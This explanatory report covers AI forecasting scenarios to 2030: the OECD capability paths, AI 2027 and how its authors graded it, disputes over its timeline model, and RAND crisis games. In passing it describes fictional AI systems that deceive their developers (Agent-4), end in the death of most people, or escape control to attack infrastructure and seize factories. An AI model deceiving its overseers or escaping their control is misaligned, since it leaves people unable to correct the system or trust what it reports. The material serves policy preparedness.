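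Hobbs and colleagues treat laws, investment and public opinion only as factors that might speed up or slow down AI development. They leave open what employers and governments would do with the resulting capabilities, and note that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption. A labour ministry in Chile and a health regulator in Norway can therefore start from the same path and add their own assumptions.

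Progress in AI capabilities can't be completely separated from the use of AI, because developers need customers or investors to pay for each new generation of models. A planner who combines very rapid progress with very little use has to explain how developers would fund that progress.

### Nine abilities on a five-level scale

Each path comes with scores from the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD released in June 2025 in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. More than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. The indicators compare AI with people on nine abilities and rate each from level 1 to level 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI researchers have already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability.

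| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
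| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence (acting alone in natural surroundings) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The OECD measures AI against human abilities because these change little, whereas AI systems quickly outgrow most tests. The OECD assigns AI a level only if it performs reliably at everything up to that level, so a model that wins a mathematics contest but fails at everyday problems may not move up a level.

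The scores are rough. The OECD acknowledges that formal tests are lacking for abilities such as social interaction and creativity, so it relies on expert judgment for these, and that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Each score also describes the best performance in the field, so the nine scores need not all belong to one system. Because the levels are not equal steps, averaging the scores would make little sense.

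The starting scores were also old. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, but the OECD had settled its ratings in November 2024. Between those dates, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That might not have changed any score under the OECD's strict rule, but some of the two-level gain in problem solving on the "continues" path may have happened before the path began. The OECD planned a first update of the ratings for early 2026.

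### What could send AI down each path

If progress stalls, AI in 2030 still needs detailed instructions and frequent checking. If it slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that can finish well-defined tasks on a computer. If it continues, AI completes many month-long professional projects under general direction. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own strategy when circumstances change.

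Hobbs and colleagues give a historical parallel for each path. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. These parallels show that all four patterns occur in technology, but they don't show which one AI will follow.

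AI progress to 2030 depends heavily on whether developers can keep building bigger models. The computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that this growth could continue until 2030, when the largest training run might use 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4 and draw about 6 gigawatts of electricity. All the data centres in the United States today draw about 20. There would probably be enough chips and power, but investors might refuse to pay for them if the models did not earn enough.

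The path also depends on whether new skills carry over from one kind of task to another. Much recent progress has come from rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming. If a model trained this way also gets better at negotiating a contract or planning a hospital's winter staffing, progress could easily continue. If the gains stay within subjects where a computer can check the answers, the "slows" path is more likely.

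The "accelerates" path relies partly on AI speeding up AI research. Trials of coding assistants gave conflicting results. In one, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers completed 26 percent more tasks with AI. In another, experienced developers were about 20 percent slower with AI, though they believed it had helped. Both trials used tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for governments, cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Experts in AI forecasting put it at 20 percent, and generalist forecasters with strong records put it at 8 percent.

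Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their paths. They interviewed nine experts, eight from universities and one from Britain's AI Security Institute. Most of the performance levels they expected for 2030 matched the "slows" or "continues" path, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The sample is too small to show what experts in the field believe, and it includes no one employed by an AI company.

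### Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI

The four main paths assume that AI's different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Since this may not happen, Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each path. Some variants change a single score. For example, Socially-Limited AI is the "slows" path with social interaction still at level 2. Others change several scores, because abilities depend on one another.

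Forgetful AI is a variant of the "continues" path in which developers fail to give AI a good long-term memory. The score for knowledge, learning and memory stays at 3 instead of rising to 4. Social interaction drops from 3 to 2, since it is hard to deal well with people one doesn't remember, and problem solving drops from 4 to 3. In Digital-Only AI, another variant of that path, memory is fine but AI performs badly in the physical world. Vision is at 3 instead of 4, and physical manipulation and robotic intelligence are at 2 instead of 3.

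The effect on employment would be quite different. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's scores with the levels that each occupation requires. The smaller the gap, the more exposed the occupation is. It finds that current AI comes closest to the levels required for routine information processing and administrative work.

The same comparison works for the variants. In this invented example, a benefits caseworker follows the same families for years, and a hotel cleaner works in rooms that differ slightly each time.

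| Ability | Caseworker needs | Cleaner needs | Continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

On the main path, AI has every ability listed for both the caseworker and the cleaner. Forgetful AI falls short only on three of the caseworker's abilities, and Digital-Only AI only on three of the cleaner's. A labour ministry that planned only for the main path would not see that one group might need help much sooner than the other. The OECD suggests that where AI has only some of the abilities a job needs, workers with the missing ones could work alongside it.

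The two variants raise different questions for regulators, though Hobbs and colleagues don't discuss policy for either. On the main path, AI can learn on the job to some extent, so a hospital system that passes an inspection in January may behave differently in June, and the inspector has to come back. With Forgetful AI, an inspection would probably stay valid for longer, but the inspector would have to ask who makes sure the system is given the patient's full history. With Digital-Only AI, a government could put off rules for household robots and focus on office software.

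### Extending the trend to 2030

To make the paths more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. For software, they started from a horizon of 137 minutes at 50 percent success and a doubling time of seven months. (Their text gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes.) They assumed different growth for each path.

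| Path | Assumed growth | Software tasks by mid-2030, as published | The same in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1.2 |
| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | 14.6 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over one month | Over 18 |

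The figure for the "continues" path is easy to check. From October 2025 to June 2030 is 56 months, enough for eight doublings:

137 × 2^(56/7) = 137 × 256 ≈ 35,000 minutes ≈ 584 hours

Dividing 584 hours by 24 gives the published 24 days. But METR's task lengths measure working time, and a full-time employee would need almost 15 weeks to work 584 hours. A reader who took "24 days" to mean 24 working days would underestimate the projection by a factor of three. The published "month" is similarly misleading, since it means about 730 hours, or more than four months of full-time work.

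All these figures are for tasks that AI completes half the time. Hobbs and colleagues also projected the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, starting from 26 minutes for GPT-5 and using the same doubling time. Eight doublings give about 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. AI would still fail one in five tasks of that length, which is too often for many jobs.

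The projections for other kinds of work rest on less data. AI could operate a computer to do tasks that take a person 1.8 minutes, and that length was doubling every four months. Hobbs and colleagues project that by 2030 it will exceed a month, at least a 24,000-fold increase. Such a long extrapolation magnifies any error in the doubling time. The time a car could drive without human help doubled only every 20 months, which gives some support to Digital-Only AI. But performance with simulated robot arms doubled every six months, so not all physical tasks lag.

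The assumption behind the "accelerates" path cannot hold for long. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, the time needed for n doublings is:

7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)² + … = 70 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total stays below 70 months no matter how many doublings are added. Taken literally, this means AI could do tasks of any length by August 2031. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this result by extrapolating no further than their one-month limit, and they call the 10 percent figure relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3 percent faster. The date therefore depends on the percentage chosen, and no measurement supports any particular choice.

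### A stall that has already been overtaken

In the "stalls" path, the limit for software in 2030 is one doubling from 137 minutes, or about four and a half hours. In February 2026, the month the OECD published the scenarios, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the lower end of METR's range, five hours, was above the 2030 limit.

In November, press reports put GPT-6 Astra at about one work week. On the "continues" path the figure for that month would be:

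137 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 496 minutes ≈ 8 hours

By this measure, AI was about five times ahead of the "continues" path and close to the two days (48 hours) that the "slows" path reaches only in mid-2030. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks along the way and later measured GPT-5 at about three hours instead of 137 minutes. But starting from three hours would raise the expected figure only to about 11 hours, still far below a work week.

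The "stalls" path is no longer possible for software, unless something such as a worldwide ban takes existing models out of use. It may still be right for other abilities. METR's software tests do not measure how well AI handles a group conversation or an unfamiliar kitchen. The level 2 scores for social interaction and physical manipulation could easily still apply in 2030.

Progress could also stop now. Hobbs and colleagues mention the possibility of rapid gains until 2027 followed by a plateau. Planners can keep the "stalls" path if they move its starting point. Under the original rule of one more doubling and then none, a horizon of one work week would level off at two work weeks. Even if progress stalled, a company that planned to have staff check its AI every few hours because AI could not handle longer tasks would have to revise that plan.

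GO-Science's scenarios don't include a standstill in AI capabilities. A British department that wants to test a policy against one could use the OECD's updated "stalls" path and add its own assumptions about adoption and jobs.

### From the OECD to the International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report drew on work with the OECD and includes all four paths in its chapter on capabilities by 2030, with a description, a possible cause and the historical parallel for each. It also considers all four plausible and says that experts disagree about which is most likely. It therefore argues that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios, because officials could either underestimate fast-growing capabilities or overreact to advances that never become useful in practice.

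The Safety Report does not independently confirm the paths, because members of its writing team contributed to the OECD's paper and its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine experts interviewed. But the collaboration gave the scenarios a much wider audience among governments than a working paper usually gets.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that AI will complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, while Hobbs and colleagues give 24 days for the "continues" path. Both use a seven-month doubling time, but the Safety Report's projection is for an 80 percent success rate and the 24-day figure is for 50 percent. An official who quotes either number should give the success rate with it.

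The Safety Report leaves out the nine scores and the eight variants. It places the four paths on a single scale from stagnation to human-level AI, although it warns elsewhere that AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder. Regulators can use the four paths to consider how fast AI will improve, but they need the variants to ask which abilities will improve first.

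## AI 2027, a single detailed story checked against events

The OECD's paths summarize AI in 2030 with nine scores and don't describe the world around it. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a single story that describes both in detail, including fictional companies, budgets, spies and a street protest in Washington. It gives dates and figures that readers can compare with events, and they have had more than a year and a half to do so.

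The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and extra computing power for the rest, so overall progress is about 25 percent faster. Agent-2 can triple the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, and during that year AI surpasses people at every task. Meanwhile China, short of chips, pools its companies' AI research and prepares to steal OpenBrain's model.

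### Written forward, one period at a time

The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take roles in an unfolding crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They also separately forecast when AI would take over coding, how fast it would improve afterward and what goals it might have. They worked on these forecasts alongside the story, so they did not simply derive the plot from them.

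AI 2027 has two endings, a disastrous one finished first and a more hopeful one written afterwards from roughly the same premises. They split in autumn 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending they keep using it because China is close behind, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they restrict Agent-4, bring in outside researchers and build a safer replacement. Humanity survives, but a few people hold enormous power.

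Because the story has a single fork, a planner can see what one decision might change and ask who would have the authority to make it. But the hopeful ending also depends on the researchers solving a hard technical problem in the time they gain, so the story can't show that slowing down would be enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already tried this method in August 2021, when he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story starting in 2022. More than a year before ChatGPT was released, he foresaw training runs costing $100 million, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and models that reason step by step before answering. He also expected AI-driven propaganda to split the internet into rival ideological zones, which has not happened on that scale. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the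 promised sequel.

The 2021 story is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where AI was heading, but weaker evidence for the method, because people remember the scenario that came true and forget the others. The sequel, AI 2027, also attempts a harder forecast. AI 2027 says that its forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends, while the later part depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. It says the changes it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

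The year in the title of AI 2027 was the authors' mode for the arrival of AGI, the single year they thought most likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that their medians were somewhat later, but readers often took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 43 percent later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, the year the cumulative probability passes 50 percent.

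### How the authors graded 2025

Kokotajlo and his co-authors said their goal for AI 2027 was predictive accuracy, whereas most scenario planners do not claim to predict anything. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published a first set of grades in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | The best score was 74.5% |
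| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| AI assistants that use a computer appear but struggle to attract users | This happened |

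For predictions with numbers, the graders estimated a "pace", where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. On SWE-bench, for example, scores started at 72 percent and the predicted gain was 13 points. The actual gain was 2.5 points, which gives a rough pace of about 0.2.

Averaged by category, progress ran at between 58 and 66 percent of the pace AI 2027 predicted, and the graders settled on roughly 65 percent. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The results differ because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. For example, if those seven scored 100 percent and the other eight scored 50, the average across predictions would be 73 percent, but the average across five categories, with computing power as one of them, would be 60. The graders preferred to average by category because they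 cared more about what AI could do than about how much computing power went into it.

The measured pace also depended on which forecast was used for comparison. For the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the pace was 1.04 against a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but 0.66 against the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error. The lowest score, 17 percent, was for how much AI speeds up AI software research. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this score was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point, the speedup in early 2025. The authors concluded that their estimate had been too high after METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

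The graders were marking their own predictions, and their reputations depend on the result. They reported several embarrassing misses and published a spreadsheet of the numerical grades, so outsiders can check much of the grading. The verbal predictions are easier to grade generously. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A stricter grader might have marked the prediction wrong, but the graders called this a potential counterexample and said it was unclear how much it should count, since users had partly prompted it.

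In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the rise may come from the method, because the graders had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and some predictions about computing power. They judged the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", to be more of a miss. In the story, Chinese leaders order AI companies to pool their research and give one group almost half the country's AI computing power. The graders said they were not experts on China, but thought they would have heard if this had happened. An estimate of pace can't capture an error like that, because it only applies when the same events happen at a different speed.

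METR's later figures allow another check. The authors' 2025 model, run at the story's pace, implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about three work weeks with 80 percent success. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a time horizon of about one work week at 50 percent success, so its 80 percent horizon must be shorter. Even starting from one week, reaching three would take 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent rate, which means March 2027 at the earliest. If Astra's 80 percent horizon is only a quarter as long as its 50 percent horizon, the date moves to autumn 2027. AI progress therefore seems to be behind the story on this measure, probably by months.

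### What a slower pace does to a date

Kokotajlo treats the grading as a way of forecasting. He writes a detailed path, waits, measures how fast the world is moving along it, and shifts the remaining dates. The sum is:

new date = start + (old date − start) / pace

In the August update, the start is April 2025 and the milestone is the "automated coder", which the formula places at the beginning of 2027. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The story allows 21 months. At a pace of 75 percent, it takes 21 / 0.75 = 28 months, which moves the date to August 2027. The same sum gives these dates for the start and end of the rapid progress that the story puts in 2027:

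| Pace | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

So a pace that sounds much slower can move a near date by less than a year. A government that needs three years to build an inspection agency would be late in every row. However, the delay is longer for more distant dates, and the formula assumes a constant pace. In February the graders expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Their estimate at the 65 percent pace was late 2027 to mid-2029, and allowing for this slowdown moved it to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

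Kokotajlo, the lead author, has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that by late 2025 he had shifted his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Why a detailed story feels more likely than it is

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable but often more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

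Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Another experiment avoids this problem and is closer to scenario planning. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the two together. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

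Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 90 percent likely and independent of the others. The chance that all ten happen is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A reader who thinks each of ten independent steps in a story is 90 percent likely should still see about a 65 percent chance that at least one fails. Real steps usually depend on each other, which can improve the odds. If the first step is 90 percent likely and each of the other nine is 97 percent likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has about a 68 percent chance of coming true. Writing forward encourages this kind of reasoning, because writers ask what would follow from what they have already described. But a story can never be more likely than its least likely step, and one as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to get something wrong.

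In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. He and his co-authors also argue that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. They offered prizes for the best competing scenarios.

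The theft of OpenBrain's model raises a question about timing that a table of scores would not. Chinese intelligence officers think they can steal a model only once, because OpenBrain will then tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, which might by then be too well protected to steal. A security official reading this might realise that a company needs protection before its best model exists, since a thief may strike early. The official can act on that without believing that China will attempt the theft in a particular month. Planners who use a story like this should identify the few steps their plan depends on and estimate how likely those are.

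Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that the content of *AI 2027* was the team's best guess, but that they had Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrite it several times to make it more engaging. Good prose attracts readers, but it may also make the events seem more likely to them. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the work both as a forecast and as speculative fiction.

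### The dispute over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism concerns the model behind the dates. In the post *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) found fault with the curves, code and graphs. The main target was an assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon might take 10 percent less time than the one before, as in the OECD's "accelerates" path.

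That assumption makes the forecast depend mostly on the assumed curve and surprisingly little on present abilities. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. By the same sum as for the OECD's path, if AI needs ten more doublings to automate coding, it gets there in about 33 months. If it needs 20, because its present time horizon is a thousand times shorter, it takes about 44. With a constant five-month doubling time, the same difference would add 50 months instead of 11.

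The authors had reasons for the curve. A system that can handle a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one, and if AI ever matches people on tasks of any length, its time horizon becomes infinite. These reasons support some acceleration at some point, but not an acceleration of 10 percent per doubling, starting now. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, concedes that the curve was poorly justified but argues that people still have to use imperfect models to make decisions. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

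Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and released an improved model in June 2025, though titotal held that most of the objections still applied. Lifland called the original the least bad model available and said that publishing it had allowed others to find its faults. In 2025, his own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The August 2026 update also acknowledges "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, partly because people disagree so much about the shape of the curve.

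The update adds two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the second, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. But if programmers are only 1.04 times as fast today, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. A speedup also does not prove that AI could do the job without programmers.

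All three methods give similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs, and the authors say they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Sarma and colleagues report that independent researchers have not systematically tested the influential models in this field, and they recommend funding such tests.

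Titotal's criticism weakens the story's dates much more than its plot. The theft or the committee's vote could happen in 2027 or 2035. If the model is wrong, the story is still nearly as useful for deciding what to prepare for, but it could badly mislead planners about how soon to act. Titotal was most worried about people basing life decisions on the model, and reported having seen this happen.

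### When the readers are also the characters

A forecast about people can change what they do, an effect known as reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a steady rate. Chip companies adopted it as a timetable, and each tried to keep up because it expected its rivals to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

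*AI 2027* could make its own predictions more or less likely to come true. An executive who reads that the winner automates AI research first might hurry to do so, and officials in Washington and Beijing might each conclude that the other side is already racing. Or the disaster in the story might frighten people into better security and slower development, which could prevent it. Either response would make the predictions harder to grade. If progress ran at 75 percent of the predicted pace, the authors may have misjudged the technology, or some readers may have taken the warning seriously.

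Officials clearly noticed the scenario. Vice President JD Vance said in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The same worry leads the committee to disaster in the scenario's race ending. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, according to the AI Futures Project. Neither event shows that anyone changed a law, a budget or a training run because of the story. Showing that would take evidence such as a memo that cites the scenario as a reason for a decision, or an official's account of what they would otherwise have done.

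The authors have since become more open about wanting to influence events. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they describe as the least bad plan they know of, and in August they proposed ways to regulate the pace of American AI development. They also clarified that their forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This assumption separates the technology from politics but makes the forecasts harder to score. OpenAI has already paused some training and held back a model. If the automated coder arrives late, the authors will have to estimate how much of the delay came from such decisions before anyone can tell whether they were wrong about the technology.

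## RAND's crisis games about advanced AI

RAND researchers use tabletop exercises, like those behind *AI 2027*, to find out what governments would lack in a crisis caused by advanced AI. In October 2025 Girven, one of the researchers, reported that the team had run 52 games with nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each game lasts two hours, so an average game had about 13 players. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

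Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The team thinks the US government will probably deal with AGI mainly by reacting to one crisis after another, rather than by making policy in advance. If so, it helps to know beforehand what officials will wish they had in a crisis.

### How a "Day After" game works

RAND calls these games "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and its use in a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. Each player represents an office, such as the Treasury or the State Department, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. The players don't have to prepare.

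The crisis usually takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the briefing mentions a change, players assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are the same as today.

Robot Insurgency begins with an expert briefing the players on a huge cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. In Los Angeles 26 people are dead, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, then discuss their aims and the courses of action their fictional staff have drawn up. They have to recommend to the president how to respond.

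The game then jumps ahead a week. The expert reports that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate. The players advise the president again, and the facilitator asks them to reconsider their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

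Throughout the game, a notetaker records the questions that decisions depend on, the response capabilities that players want, and the playbooks (plans written in advance for a particular type of crisis) that they lack. The notetaker also records needs that players only imply. For example, if a player asks whether the government can switch off delivery drones without grounding medical ones, the notetaker might record a need for targeted shutdowns. RAND analysts who watched the games then compare the notes from several runs and write up the points that recur.

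In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked, as the table shows. The table's last column is an inference from the players' reasoning.

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured | What a wrong guess could cost |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan | A conflict with a country whose help the US needs |
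| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition that includes China | Time, if the real attacker is an AI that is still spreading |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks | Exposure of American defences to the attacker, if it was China |

Suppose the players think the attacker is 60 percent likely to be China, 30 percent likely to be a rogue AI and 10 percent likely to be terrorists. If they act on their best guess, they have a 40 percent chance of choosing the wrong response. The players therefore wanted the government to get better at identifying attackers quickly. They also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

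Other problems had no such answer. Players in every run wanted to strike back at the AI agents, with ideas ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could also wreck the electronics in hospitals. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment the country needed. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up by the two governments before any crisis.

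### Thirty years of the same questions

RAND used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to computer networks in the 1990s. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe a game they ran six times between January and June 1995 to support a new Pentagon board. Senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry faced a conflict, set around 2000, between Iran and the United States and its allies, in which attackers could reach computer networks inside the United States.

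Those players, too, found it hard to tell who was attacking, or even whether a failure was an attack. They liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of systems, rules and incentives that would keep the country running. In Robot Insurgency, players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care.

The 1995 players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that it was possible. In 2025 all four groups wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, although they too doubted that the government could do it. One likely reason for the difference is that the 2025 scenario included dangerous machines, which could kill people if left on.

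Molander and colleagues looked for agreement on how serious the threat was but found none. They did notice that players almost always grew more worried as the game went on, and that they had grown more worried themselves. The players may have learned about real weaknesses, or a vivid crisis may have made an attack seem more likely than it was, much as a scenario about an invasion of Poland misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations without checking the players' new beliefs against other evidence.

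### Cyber Surprise

The clearest example of players choosing to escalate comes from Cyber Surprise, a game RAND ran six times in 2025. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes the scenario. The players, again acting as the Principals Committee, included RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior security officials.

In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software. Soon afterward, American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks they have been able to enter for years, because someone is fixing the flaws they relied on faster than anyone has before.

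Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a major typhoon, threatening communications and computer chip production. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it. The Chinese government might have ordered the attacks, its AI system might have escaped control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion.

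Many players favoured aggressive action despite this uncertainty. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared that China would gain a lasting advantage, and this seemed to justify risking retaliation.

A simple calculation shows the pressure they were under. Suppose American spies can enter 100 Chinese networks, and LING MAO closes off a fifth of the remaining ones each day. After a week, the number left would be:

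100 × 0.8^7 ≈ 21

If investigators need that week to find out who is responsible, the United States loses 79 of its 100 ways in by waiting for them. That gives an official who would normally wait for proof a reason to act without it. Nuclear strategists worry about the same incentive, because a country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike may decide to fire them early.

Yet repairing one's own software is a defensive act. When the first access disappeared, the United States had lost its ability to spy but had not been attacked. Sabotage then could have started the conflict that the players feared. Their alarm was reasonable, since LING MAO could presumably find flaws in American software too, but they had little reliable intelligence about what it could do. They also did not know how far comparable American models had progressed, which the US government could learn by testing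 them before a crisis.

The scenario itself encouraged escalation. Its designers made access vanish within days, and a slower loss might have produced more cautious advice. Nobody played China, and the game ended before China could respond. The six sessions therefore show that well-informed people can persuade themselves to act early under these conditions, but not how often real officials would, since officials would have to face the retaliation.

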